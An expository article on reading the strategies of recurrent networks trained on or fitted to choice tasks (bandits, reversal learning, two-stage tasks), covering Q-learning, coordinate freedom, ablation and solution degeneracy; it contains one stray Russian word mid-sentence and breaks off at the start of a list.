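# Interpreting the strategies of recurrent networks trained on decision tasks, and what they can show about cognition

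## Recurrent networks and cognitive models of choice

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units joined by weighted connections, and training sets the weights. A recurrent neural network also carries an internal state from one step to the next, so past inputs affect later outputs. This suits it to decisions that unfold over time. Psychologists and neuroscientists train recurrent networks to do the tasks they give to people and animals, or to predict the choices that people and animals made in those tasks.

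The cognitive model, the older tool for the same work, is a small set of equations or a short program that expresses a hypothesis about how a mind makes choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes such models as "algorithmic hypotheses". Both cognitive models and recurrent networks can capture a strategy, the rule that turns past choices and outcomes into the next choice. A reader who knows the notation can see the strategy in a cognitive model's equations, but a trained network's strategy is spread over hundreds or thousands of weights.

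### The tasks

In the two-armed bandit task, named after the slot machine, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. In Wilson and Collins's running example, one option pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the session lasts 1,000 trials. The participant learns only whether the chosen option paid out, so finding the better one requires sometimes playing the worse one.

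Reversal learning is a bandit task whose reward probabilities swap without warning. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, analysed data from two monkeys choosing between options rewarded with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The probabilities swapped between trials 30 and 50 of an 80-trial block. After a few unrewarded choices in a row, the monkey has to judge whether it was unlucky or the probabilities have swapped.

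In the two-stage task, the first choice leads to one of two second-stage states, and rewards come only in the second stage. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original human version, in which each first-stage option leads to its usual state on 70% of trials (a common transition) and to the other state on 30% (a rare transition). The participant then chooses again, between options whose reward probabilities drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. In the simpler versions for rats and mice, the transition probabilities are typically 80% and 20%, the second stage offers no real choice, and the better state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the worse with probability 0.2 until the two swap.

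Evidence accumulation takes place within a single trial. In one widely used version, rats hear two trains of random clicks, one from the left and one from the right, and get water for turning to the side that produced more. In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, the trains last 0.2 to 1 second and the two click rates always add up to 40 per second, so their ratio sets the difficulty. A common model of the rat is a running total that each click pushes to one side or the other. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, the total stops moving once it hits a bound, so later clicks have no effect. Unlike the bandit, this task has a correct answer on every trial, which affects how one can train a network on it.

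### Q-learning, worked through one trial

The standard cognitive model of the bandit is Q-learning. It keeps one number for each option, the action value Q(a), as an estimate of how much reward the option brings. After option a yields r (1 for a reward, 0 for none), its value moves part of the way towards the outcome:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

The term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the value absorbs, and the unchosen option keeps its old value. A choice rule called softmax then turns values into probabilities. For two options A and B it reads:

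P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices depend on the options' values. When β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and when β is very large, the agent almost always chooses the higher-valued one.

If α = 0.1, β = 5, Q(A) = 0.5 and Q(B) = 0.3, then P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)), or about 0.73. If the participant picks A and gets no reward, the prediction error is −0.5, Q(A) falls to 0.45, and P(A) on the next trial is about 0.68. A reward of 1 would instead have raised Q(A) to 0.55 and P(A) to about 0.78. With α = 0.5, the unrewarded choice would have lowered Q(A) to 0.25, below Q(B), and P(A) to about 0.44.

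The quantity β(Q(A) − Q(B)) is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. At zero, the model is equally likely to choose either option. The logit was 1 before the unrewarded trial and 0.75 after it. Every model of two-option choice can be compared on this scale, whatever it computes internally. The action values are latent variables, which means they can't be observed directly, and they change from trial to trial, while the parameters α and β stay fixed.

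### Model-free, model-based and Bayesian learners

Q-learning is model-free, so reward strengthens the action that came before it, regardless of how the action led to the reward. A model-based learner instead keeps values for states, and computes an action's value from these and the probability that the action leads to each state.

The two-stage task distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a rat in the 80/20 version begins with every value at 0.5. It chooses A1, reaches state S2 by a rare transition, and finds a reward. With α = 0.1, a model-free learner raises Q(A1) to 0.55 and leaves Q(A2) at 0.5, so it leans towards repeating A1. A model-based learner instead raises the value of S2 to 0.55. A1 is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.51, while A2, which usually leads to S2, is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.54, so this learner leans towards switching. After a common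 transition and a reward, both lean towards repeating, so it is the rare transitions that distinguish them. This calculation assumes that the transition probabilities are known and fixed. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports a mouse version in which they also change, so a model-based learner has to keep re-estimating them.

A Bayesian learner starts from a description of how the task works. In reversal learning, it tracks the probability that A is currently the better option. After each outcome, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule and then allows for a small chance that the options have just swapped. If the reward probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, an unrewarded choice of A lowers the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.3, and a 2% chance of a swap raises it to about 0.31. A rewarded choice of B would have the same effect. Q-learning lacks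 this symmetry because an unrewarded choice of A does not change Q(B).

### The recurrent update

A recurrent network replaces these hand-written updates with a general-purpose one:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input, which in a bandit task is usually the previous choice and its outcome. The hidden state h(t) is the list of numbers, one per unit, that the network carries forward. W holds the weights from the old state to the new one, U holds the weights on the input, b is a list of offsets, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. A readout, V h(t) + c, gives each option a score, and softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities. The details vary between implementations. For example, *PsychRNN* (Ehrlich, Stone and colleagues, 2021), a software package for training such networks on cognitive tasks, uses a continuous-time form with noise in the state.

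Basic recurrent networks have trouble learning to hold information for long, and gated units help. A common type, the gated recurrent unit, updates its state h by h(t) = (1 − z) n + z h(t−1), where n is a candidate for the new value and z is a gate between 0 and 1. The unit computes n and z from the input and the old state. It keeps its old value when z is near 1 and replaces it with n when z is near 0. The update can be rearranged as h(t) = h(t−1) + (1 − z)(n − h(t−1)), which is the Q-learning update with n in place of the reward and 1 − z in place of the learning rate. The difference is that n and z can change on every trial, depending on anything the network has stored.

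Ji-An and colleagues point out that cognitive models and recurrent networks share a general structure, in which the last choice and its outcome update an internal state, and that state sets the probabilities of the next choice. In a cognitive model, a researcher chooses the state variables and writes the update by hand, whereas a network learns both through training.

A recurrent network and a cognitive model can sometimes be exactly equivalent. *Excessive Flexibility?* (Katahira, 2025) considers a variant of Q-learning with forgetting, in which the value of the unchosen option decays towards zero at the learning rate α. Let D be Q(A) − Q(B). Each trial multiplies D by 1 − α, then adds α if A was rewarded or subtracts α if B was rewarded. This is a recurrent network with a single linear unit, whose recurrent weight is 1 − α, input weight is α and output weight is β. The learning rate could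 therefore be read from the weights. Inspecting weights one by one would not work for a network of fifty units, which has 2,500 recurrent weights.

### Training for the task and training on recorded choices

Training usually starts from random weights. The researcher defines a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their target, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. For a recurrent network, the algorithm first unrolls the computation in time, treating each time step as one layer of a deep network (Yang and Wang, 2020, *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*). It can then use an error late in a sequence to adjust how the network handles an early input.

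What a network learns depends on its training target. A task-trained network learns to earn reward or give correct answers. If the task has a correct answer, that answer can serve as the target. Yang and Wang use the random-dot task, another evidence-accumulation task, in which animals report the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots. The network receives a stream of noisy evidence, positive for one direction and negative for the other, and has to output the sign of its average. A bandit task has no correct answer on any single trial, so researchers can instead use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward.

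A behaviour-fitted network learns to predict the choices that people or animals made, right or wrong. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses the now usual method, in which a gated network predicts each human response from the current task inputs and that person's earlier responses and feedback. The network never performs the task itself during training. In an early example, *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted behaviour like their subjects', even where that meant doing the task badly.

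These two kinds of network help answer different questions about cognition. Task training addresses what Yang and Wang call the "why" question. If a network trained only to do the task well comes to resemble an animal, the demands of the task may be enough to explain the resemblance. This inference is uncertain, because a network can do well with a strategy that no animal uses, and an agent trained for reward on the two-stage task differed from real animals. Fitting a network to behaviour addresses how a particular rat or group of people gets from a history of outcomes to a choice, including mistaken choices. On its own, it doesn't explain why they choose that way.

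The training target can also affect what a network predicts about the brain. Radmard (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained networks to reproduce the full distribution of behavioural responses, including errors. The dynamics of these networks matched qualitative features of recordings from macaques. Networks trained to do the task optimally, or fitted to only a few summary measures of behaviour, did not produce those features. Real data were too scarce for training, so the networks learned from surrogate responses generated by a separate statistical model. The match therefore depends partly on how well that model captured the behaviour.

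### Likelihood and held-out prediction

Researchers fit cognitive models and networks to behaviour in the same way, by maximum likelihood. The model assigns a probability to each choice the participant made, given everything that happened before it, and the fit is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. In the worked trial above, the model gave A a probability of 0.73 and the participant chose A, which adds −0.31 to the total. A choice of B would have added −1.31. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 on every trial, so a useful model has to do better than that on average. Fitting means searching for the parameter values, whether there are two parameters or several thousand, that bring the total as close to zero as possible.

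A model can fit the data used to train it well and still predict new choices poorly. Wilson and Collins give the extreme example of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person did, which fits perfectly but cannot predict any other choice. For small models, statisticians correct the score with a penalty for each parameter. Katahira notes that this correction does not carry over to networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to their flexibility. Researchers can instead score a model on held-out choices, which were not used to fit it.

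Each choice in a learning task depends on the ones before it, so researchers need to consider which data to hold out. Ji-An and colleagues cut each animal's data into blocks of about 150 trials and sorted the blocks into ten parts. They trained on eight parts, used one to choose among training settings and one for the final score, and rotated until every part had served as the test. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, held out whole people instead. They trained on 690 participants, used 86 to choose settings, and tested on another 86. Their scores therefore measure how well a common strategy carries over to new people, whereas Ji-An and colleagues' scores measure how well a model captures one animal.

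Held-out scores also help explain why a cognitive model fails to predict some choices. Dezfouli and colleagues observe that the cause may be randomness in human behaviour, which no model could predict, or a mechanism that the model lacks. If a flexible network predicts the same held-out choices better, that is evidence of a missing mechanism, but not proof. Katahira showed in simulations that a single network can infer from early trials whether a learner is fast or slow and adjust its later predictions. A cognitive model with one learning rate for everybody cannot do this, so it may predict choices less accurately than the network even when its equations are right.

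### Prediction without a readable hypothesis

Recurrent networks often predict choices better than hand-built cognitive models. In the data of Eckstein and colleagues, a recurrent network predicted 68.3% of choices, compared with 60.6% for the best hand-built model. But a higher score does not show what the network has learned, and Katahira concludes that such networks cannot replace cognitive models, in which the proposed process is explicit.

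Dezfouli and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the choices of 101 participants, some healthy and some with depression or bipolar disorder, who pressed one of two buttons to win chocolates or crackers. In the healthy and depressed groups, a reward made people less likely to press the same button again. Ordinary Q-learning cannot produce this effect at any setting of α or β, because a reward always raises the value of the button that earned it. The network reproduced the effect without being designed to. It also predicted held-out participants better than every other model tested, including a more flexible version of Q-learning that the researchers had designed to allow for the effect.

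To find out what else the network had learned, the researchers fed it invented sequences of choices and rewards and watched its predictions. Their first sequences did not reveal a pattern common in the patients, who tended to alternate between the buttons in runs of matching length. The researchers noticed this only when they went back to the recorded choices, and they then had to design new sequences by hand to elicit the pattern from the network.

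## Why the internal state of a trained network is hard to read

A researcher who has trained a recurrent network can look up every weight and record the hidden state on every trial, which is far more than any brain recording allows. The network's strategy may still be unclear. Size is part of the reason, but much of the difficulty is already present in a network with two units.

### One strategy in two layouts

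The loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same choice probabilities on every trial have the same loss, even if their hidden states arrange the information differently.

Take a learner with two latent variables. The reward trace v tracks which side has paid out, and the choice trace c tracks which side the learner has chosen. Let s be +1 for a left choice and −1 for a right choice, and let r be 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise:

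v ← 0.7v + 0.3sr

c ← 0.2c + 0.8s

logit of choosing left = 3v + c

The reward trace loses 30% of its value per trial, so a reward still affects the learner's choices several trials later. The choice trace loses 80% per trial, so it mostly reflects the last choice. It makes the learner more likely to repeat that choice. Neither trace affects the other. Written as a linear network, this learner has the recurrent matrix [[0.7, 0], [0, 0.2]] and the readout (3, 1).

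Now rotate the state by 45 degrees, so that the two units hold h₁ = (v − c)/√2 and h₂ = (v + c)/√2. The same learner becomes:

h₁ ← 0.45h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.21sr − 0.57s

h₂ ← 0.25h₁ + 0.45h₂ + 0.21sr + 0.57s

logit of choosing left = 1.41h₁ + 2.83h₂

The recurrent matrix is now [[0.45, 0.25], [0.25, 0.45]], and anyone who saw only these weights would probably describe two units exciting each other. But the network makes the same choices as before, because the logit is the same after any sequence of choices and rewards. For example, after one rewarded left choice, starting from zero, v is 0.3 and c is 0.8, so the original logit is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. In the rotated version, h₁ is −0.35 and h₂ is 0.78, so the logit is −0.5 + 2.2 = 1.7. If the learner then goes right and gets no reward, both logits are −0.01.

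Any invertible matrix T could replace the rotation. The state h becomes Th, the recurrent matrix W becomes TWT⁻¹, the input weights U become TU, and the readout V becomes VT⁻¹. Each T cancels with a T⁻¹, so the output stays the same. T can also stretch the state. The reward trace could be ten times larger with a readout weight of 0.3 instead of 3, so the size of a unit's activity doesn't show how important the unit is.

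A change of coordinates does not alter the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a state along a particular direction, called an eigenvector. The rotated matrix multiplies states along (1, 1) by 0.7 and states along (−1, 1) by 0.2, so an analyst who computes the eigenvectors recovers the two independent traces and their decay rates. A network with one linear unit is even easier to read because a change of coordinates does not alter its single recurrent weight, which is why the learning rate could be read in the example from Katahira.

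This recovery works only because the traces decay at different rates. If both kept 70% of their value per trial, the logit L would follow a single equation, L ← 0.7L + 0.9sr + 0.8s, and nobody could tell from the choices whether the learner had one trace or two.

The original and rotated networks have the same strategy, so it can still be identified despite coordinate freedom, but single units and single weights are the wrong place to look for it, and comparing hidden states directly can mislead. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analysed this problem in two-layer linear networks without recurrence. Large families of networks could do a task equally well with almost arbitrary hidden activity. When networks that computed different functions were compared, a standard measure of similarity between their activity patterns was sometimes statistically significant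 and sometimes not. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights narrowed the range of possible hidden activity, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or good generalisation did not. A system with unreliable connections may therefore have less freedom than the algebra allows.

The problem also affects the study of individual differences. Researchers often compare people by the fitted parameters of a cognitive model, such as their learning rates. *Disentangled behavioural representations* points out that the parameters and activity of a fitted recurrent network are generally too high-dimensional and hard to interpret to compare in this way.

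### Nonlinear units, gates and entangled updates

Most networks pass their state through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which removes most of the freedom to change coordinates. Rotating a state before applying tanh to each unit generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The only changes of coordinates that always commute with tanh are reordering the units and flipping their signs. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (1993), proved that for almost all networks of this kind, without offsets and starting from a zero state, two networks that give the same outputs for every input sequence have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. A network with n units therefore has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions, which is 8 for two units and about 3 × 10⁷⁹ for fifty.

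Under this theorem the behaviour fixes the weights, but that helps less in practice than it might seem. Weights can be unique and still be hard to read. The theorem also requires exact agreement on every possible real-valued input, while a two-armed bandit supplies only four inputs (left or right, rewarded or not). Approximate agreement is much easier to get, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If we divide the state of the two-trace learner by 100, multiply the readout by 100 and apply tanh to each unit, the original and rotated versions still agree to within about 0.001 in the logit.

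Nonlinearity also makes the dynamics harder to describe. In a linear network, one set of eigenvalues describes the dynamics everywhere, but in a tanh network the effect of a small change in the state depends on where the state is. Analysts can still linearise the network around its fixed points, but the approximation holds only near those points.

Gates let the rate of forgetting change from trial to trial. Suppose that after an unrewarded choice the reward trace keeps 40% of its value instead of 70%, while the choice trace behaves as before. In the original layout, one recurrent weight changes. In the rotated layout, the matrix goes from [[0.45, 0.25], [0.25, 0.45]] to [[0.3, 0.1], [0.1, 0.3]]. All four weights change, and the units seem to excite each other less after an unrewarded choice, although the only change in the learner is that it forgets old rewards faster.

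Some strategies would be tangled in any coordinates. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), use the example of a leaky actor-critic agent. It keeps a running average V of recent rewards, whichever option produced them, and a preference θ for each option. When it chooses an option that it had probability π of choosing, the preference changes like this:

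θ ← (1 − α_f)θ + α_l(r − V)(1 − π)

Here α_f is the forgetting rate and α_l is the learning rate. The update depends on the choice, the reward, the average V and the current preferences, which enter through π. If π is constant, a reward shifts the preference four times as far when V is 0.2 as when V is 0.8. Because the rule multiplies these quantities, no rotation would turn V and θ into independent traces.

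A reader can see how the variables in an equation depend on each other. In a trained network, that dependence has to be inferred from the weights, and every unit's gate and candidate value can depend on every other unit. Miller and colleagues say that standard architectures typically learn "highly entangled update rules", and they built a network whose training penalizes such dependence.

### Mixed units and spare units

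In the rotated learner, h₂ rises after a left choice and rises further if that choice earned a reward. It responds to a combination of task variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, so no single label fits it. Silencing units one at a time doesn't help much either, because it can produce a new strategy instead of removing part of the old one. If h₁ is held at zero, the update becomes h₂ ← 0.45h₂ + 0.21sr + 0.57s, with a logit of 2.83h₂. The resulting learner has a single trace with an intermediate decay rate, and both reward and choice still affect it.

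How mixed the units are depends partly on the nonlinearity. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained 256-unit networks on 11 cognitive tasks at once. They compared two tasks with nothing in common, pointing away from a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus units, whose output is never negative, 74% of units varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

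The researchers then tried to damage each task separately. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a floor of zero. Silencing selected units in the tanh networks scored 0.00 because it hurt both tasks. The index rose to 0.37 when they searched for a rotation of the state and then silenced some of the rotated coordinates, and to 0.47 when the search could also stretch the state. The tasks did rely on partly separate components of the state, but those components did not correspond to separate sets of units.

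A flexible enough search might find such a separation even where none exists. Saha and colleagues therefore also ran the method, in a vision network, on the exact content of an image and its category, which cannot be separated because the content determines the category. The method found no separation.

Trained networks also tend to have more units than their strategy needs. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks of one to four units often predicted an animal's choices as well as larger ones, so a fifty-unit network fitted to the same animal would have dozens of unnecessary dimensions. Task-trained networks show a similar excess. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained fifty-unit networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Eight directions accounted for 97.9% of the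 variance in the units' activity.

Albertini and Sontag show in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* that deleting a spare unit with no path to the output, either directly or through other units, does not change the behaviour. But training rarely leaves weights at exactly zero, so most spare units have some path to the output. These units also restore the freedom that tanh removed. If a network contains two copies of h₂, the readout weight of 2.83 can be split between them as 1.41 and 1.41, or as 5 and −2.17. In the второй case, one copy seems to favour left and the other right, though the split has no effect on any choice. The uniqueness theorems assume there are no such duplicates.

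### Decoding a variable and showing that the network uses it

Analysts often look for a variable in a hidden state by decoding it. They fit a weighted sum of the units' activities to the variable and test it on new trials. Success shows that the state contains the information, but the information may not affect the choice. For example, if the two-trace learner had a third unit that stored the latest reward, w ← r, and had no connection to the other units or the readout, a decoder would recover that reward perfectly from w, but the learner's choices would be exactly the same as without the unit.

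Ablation tests whether a network uses part of its state by removing that part and checking whether the behaviour changes. Removing w does not change the behaviour, but removing the direction (1, 1) from the rotated state on every trial deletes the reward trace and lowers the logit after one rewarded left choice from 1.7 to 0.8.

Saha and colleagues found the same gap in trained networks. Their 256-unit tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. A single direction in the state accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, and another for 76% of the variance in colour strength. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The researchers then searched for larger subspaces that were sufficient for each decision. Removing a 15-dimensional motion subspace cut accuracy by about 39% on motion trials and by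 less than 4% on colour trials, and removing the colour subspace did the reverse. The size of the removed subspace can't explain these losses, since each removal largely spared the other task.

Another control is to test whether removing the directions used to decode task variables does more damage than removing random ones. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Many task variables could be decoded from the model's state, but removing their directions did about as much damage as removing the same number of random ones.

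Correlation can also correctly identify which parts of a network's state matter. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), agents controlled by recurrent networks typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution to a navigation task from a fresh start, but only about 50 when they started from a saved state that had already settled. When the researchers scrambled the dimensions of that state that a correlation analysis had ranked highest, the agents needed about 250 steps again. The low-ranked dimensions were irrelevant to the task.

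An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that impairs performance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes an example in transformers, which are not recurrent. The models processed strings of brackets, and nesting depth could be decoded from their main stream of activity. Removing it from that stream had little effect, but interventions inside the attention mechanism, which selects earlier positions to draw on, suggested that the models probably did use depth information there. An ablation may also have little effect because the network holds a second copy of the variable or had already used it.

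Perturbations can test more specific predictions than ablations can. Langdon and Engel fitted a circuit of eight nodes to the activity of their fifty-unit networks, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice. In the fitted circuit, the active context inhibits the irrelevant stimulus. The motion signal recovered by a linear decoder was just as strong on colour trials, which seemed to contradict this. But pushing the network's activity along the decoder's direction barely changed its choices, while pushing it along the circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them.

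The researchers then tested the circuit by changing connections. If the circuit was right, weakening the inhibition from the motion context to the colour nodes would make colour affect choices on motion trials. They translated that one change into a pattern of small changes across the large network's recurrent weights, and the predicted errors appeared. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because most kinds of damage lower accuracy and few would produce these particular errors.

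The choice of method also affects conclusions about brains. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing this task, earlier regression analyses had shown little suppression of the irrelevant stimulus, while the circuit model showed a good deal. Langdon and Engel could not perturb the monkeys' neurons, so they examined the trials on which the animals made mistakes. Suppression was weaker on those trials, as the circuit predicts, but this evidence is only correlational.

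### Which recurrent couplings a network can lose

Perturbing the weights can also show how much of the recurrent matrix a task needs. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) studied this in plain tanh networks. The method rotates the recurrent matrix into Schur form, where everything below the diagonal blocks is zero. The blocks contain the eigenvalues, which determine how each pattern of activity sustains itself. The entries above the blocks are one-way couplings, through which one pattern drives another. The Schur form of the two-trace learner has 0.7 and 0.2 on the diagonal and no couplings, so the mutual excitation in the rotated version came entirely from the choice of coordinates.

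Dräger split the patterns into a leading group, with eigenvalues at least 90% as large as the largest, and a remainder. Dräger then deleted all the couplings within the leading group, within the remainder, or from the remainder into the leading group, and reran the network without retraining it.

In the copy task, a network receives eight symbols, each a list of eight values of +1 or −1, and must then repeat the sequence with no further input. One 72-unit network did this perfectly over 128 symbols. Deleting the couplings within the remainder left its accuracy at 1.00. Deleting those within the leading group lowered it to 0.876, and deleting those from the remainder into the leading group lowered it to 0.639. Guessing would give 0.5. A second network, which Dräger had trained under a constraint that discourages one-way couplings, had almost no such couplings, and its accuracy stayed at 1.00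 after each deletion.

The couplings within the remainder matter in three other tasks, though the copy task alone might suggest that they are clutter. In the flip-flop task, a network remembers the latest pulse on each of three channels. In sine generation, it produces a wave of a cued frequency. In context-dependent integration, it accumulates the relevant evidence and ignores the rest. Dräger trained three 64-unit networks on each task and measured error as the fraction of the target's variance that the output did not explain. An error of 1 is no better than always giving the average answer.

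| Task | Error of the intact network | Increase without couplings within the remainder | Increase without couplings from the remainder into the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.0048 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| Sine generation | 0.0036 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.0104 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The couplings that could be removed from the copy network without harming its performance were the most damaging to remove in sine generation and context-dependent integration. Couplings within the leading group mattered in the copy task but hardly at all in the flip-flop and sine tasks. No class of coupling could be safely ignored in every task, and a large change to the weights could be harmless while a smaller one severely damaged performance. Dräger therefore calls the symmetries task-restricted, meaning that two different matrices are equivalent only approximately, and only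 on the inputs from one task.

Dräger also cautions that the harmless deletions may not show redundancy in the weights. These tasks are simple, and a trained network may visit only a small part of its state space. A deleted coupling might then have no effect because the activity never reached the states where it matters, and the experiments do not distinguish this from true redundancy. They also cover few trained networks and no gated ones, which are the usual choice for fitting behaviour.

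## Why networks trained on the same task learn different solutions

Networks trained on the same task from different random weights can solve it in different ways, so an exact explanation of one network may not apply to another. Solution degeneracy is the variation among networks that perform a task equally well but differ in their behaviour on new inputs, their dynamics or their weights. Choosing different coordinates within one network changes only the description of its strategy, whereas degenerate solutions can involve different strategies.

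Degeneracy, in which networks learn different solutions to the same task, weakens the case for using trained networks to explain brains. That case assumes that a network and a brain share a mechanism because they face the same task demands. If the mechanism depends on the network's random starting weights, a match between one network and one brain could be a coincidence.

### A task with many perfect solutions

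A single linear unit can show how this happens. The unit receives a pulse of size 1 through an input weight u, and on every later step it multiplies its state by a recurrent weight w. One step after the pulse arrives, the state must be exactly 1. The state is u at first and uw one step later, so any weights with uw = 1 give zero loss. With u = w = 1, the state stays at 1. With u = 2 and w = 0.5, it runs 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and fades. With u = w = −1, it runs −1, 1, −1, 1 and keeps alternating. The loss depends only on the second number in each sequence, so seeing whether the state holds, fades or alternates requires running the unit for longer than the task lasts.

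The solutions form two sets, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. No path of perfect solutions connects them, because the weight u would have to pass through zero, which makes the output zero. Which set training reaches depends on the initial weights.

In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 networks, each with two tanh units and only four weights, to move their state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a set time. The networks did this in different ways. Some had a stable fixed point near the target, which is a state that draws in nearby states and that the network keeps once it gets there. Others had a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the network goes round repeatedly, and passed the target at the right moment. In a third kind, the state passed through the target and then decayed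 to zero. Some of the solutions lay along one continuous surface in the space of weights, while others lay in isolated regions.

### Shared topology, different geometry

Researchers used to reverse-engineer one trained network and assume that others would be similar. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues tested that assumption in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), using the flip-flop, sine-generation and context-dependent integration tasks. They trained 2,880 networks per task, with 30 random starts for each combination of four architectures, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

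They compared the networks' geometry by finding the linear transformations that maximized the correlation between two networks' activity. This ignores rotations and stretching, yet the networks still clustered by architecture and nonlinearity. They also compared topology, the set of fixed points, their stability and the routes between them. In the flip-flop task, a network has to remember three signs, which have eight possible combinations. The typical network held each combination at its own stable fixed point, and the eight points were arranged like the corners of a cube. Between them were saddle points, which attract activity from some directions and repel it in others, moving the network from one corner to the next. Networks with very different geometry shared this layout.

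The agreement had exceptions. In context-dependent integration, the layout of fixed points still clustered by nonlinearity, and gated networks spread the running total over more dimensions than plain ones. The comparison of flip-flop networks also required equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers dropped the networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10% of the population but were the most likely to have a different topology.

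Maheswaranathan and colleagues also warned that the geometric measure can be misleading. When they fed the integration inputs to an untrained network, its activity could correlate more strongly with a trained network's than the activity of two trained networks with different nonlinearities correlated with each other. A high correlation between a model's activity and a brain's might therefore be weak evidence that they do the task in the same way.

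### Different dynamics from identical settings

Turner and colleagues trained 400 plain networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three other tasks, with less reassuring results. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a variable delay and reports which was larger. Some networks held the first pulse's amplitude at a slow point, where activity barely changes, while others held it in a limit cycle. The networks with limit cycles performed well even though the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle. Their outputs began to oscillate only when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than in training.

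In interval reproduction, the network receives a "ready" pulse and a "set" pulse, and has to produce a "go" pulse after an equal interval. One network used separate regions of its state space to time the two intervals. Another used a single trajectory for both. In the second network, the ready pulse started a countdown from the longest trained interval, and the set pulse moved the state to an earlier point on the same path. Both networks were correct on the trained intervals, but if the set pulse came too late, the second network had already produced its go pulse.

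Turner and colleagues reduced each network to a small graph of its states, inputs and outputs. Four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 interval-reproduction networks, so the variety was limited. The mix of types depended on architecture, and the most common type among networks of gated recurrent units never occurred in the 400 plain networks. A classifier could partly predict a network's type from its activity on trained trials, which is encouraging for neuroscientists because they usually can't run an animal through arbitrary tests.

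In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found a similar mix of regularity and variation in 20 networks that switched between four rhythms. In every network, a largely separate group of units produced the slowest rhythm, but how the three faster rhythms shared units varied from run to run. A researcher who studied only one of these networks could not have known which of its features would recur in the others.

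It is still unclear why some tasks allow more variety than others. Turner and colleagues found only quantitative differences among networks trained on context-dependent integration, consistent with the 2019 results. They conjecture that the tasks in the earlier survey constrain networks more because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own three tasks require one only at the end of the trial. Most perceptual decision tasks also require a single report at the end, so by this reasoning they would allow more variety. But networks trained on the binary-choice version of context-dependent integration have also consistently learned the standard solution, so there is at least one apparent exception.

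The training method also affects which solution a network learns. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compared networks trained by reward with networks trained on correct answers, using a context-dependent decision task. Both kinds reached high accuracy, but the networks trained on correct answers overwhelmingly settled at fixed points. The reward-trained networks more often showed quasi-periodic activity, particularly when the evidence was weak. Such activity combines several rhythms and never exactly repeats. In their surveys, Maheswaranathan and colleagues and Turner and colleagues trained networks on correct answers, while laboratory animals usually learn from reward.

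### Measuring degeneracy in 3,400 networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied what makes solutions more or less alike in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks, each on one of four tasks: the flip-flop, sine generation, delayed discrimination, or path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks with different random starting weights. Training stopped soon after a network reached a fixed, low error for its task, so differences in performance could explain little of the variation between solutions.

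Huang and colleagues measured degeneracy in three ways:

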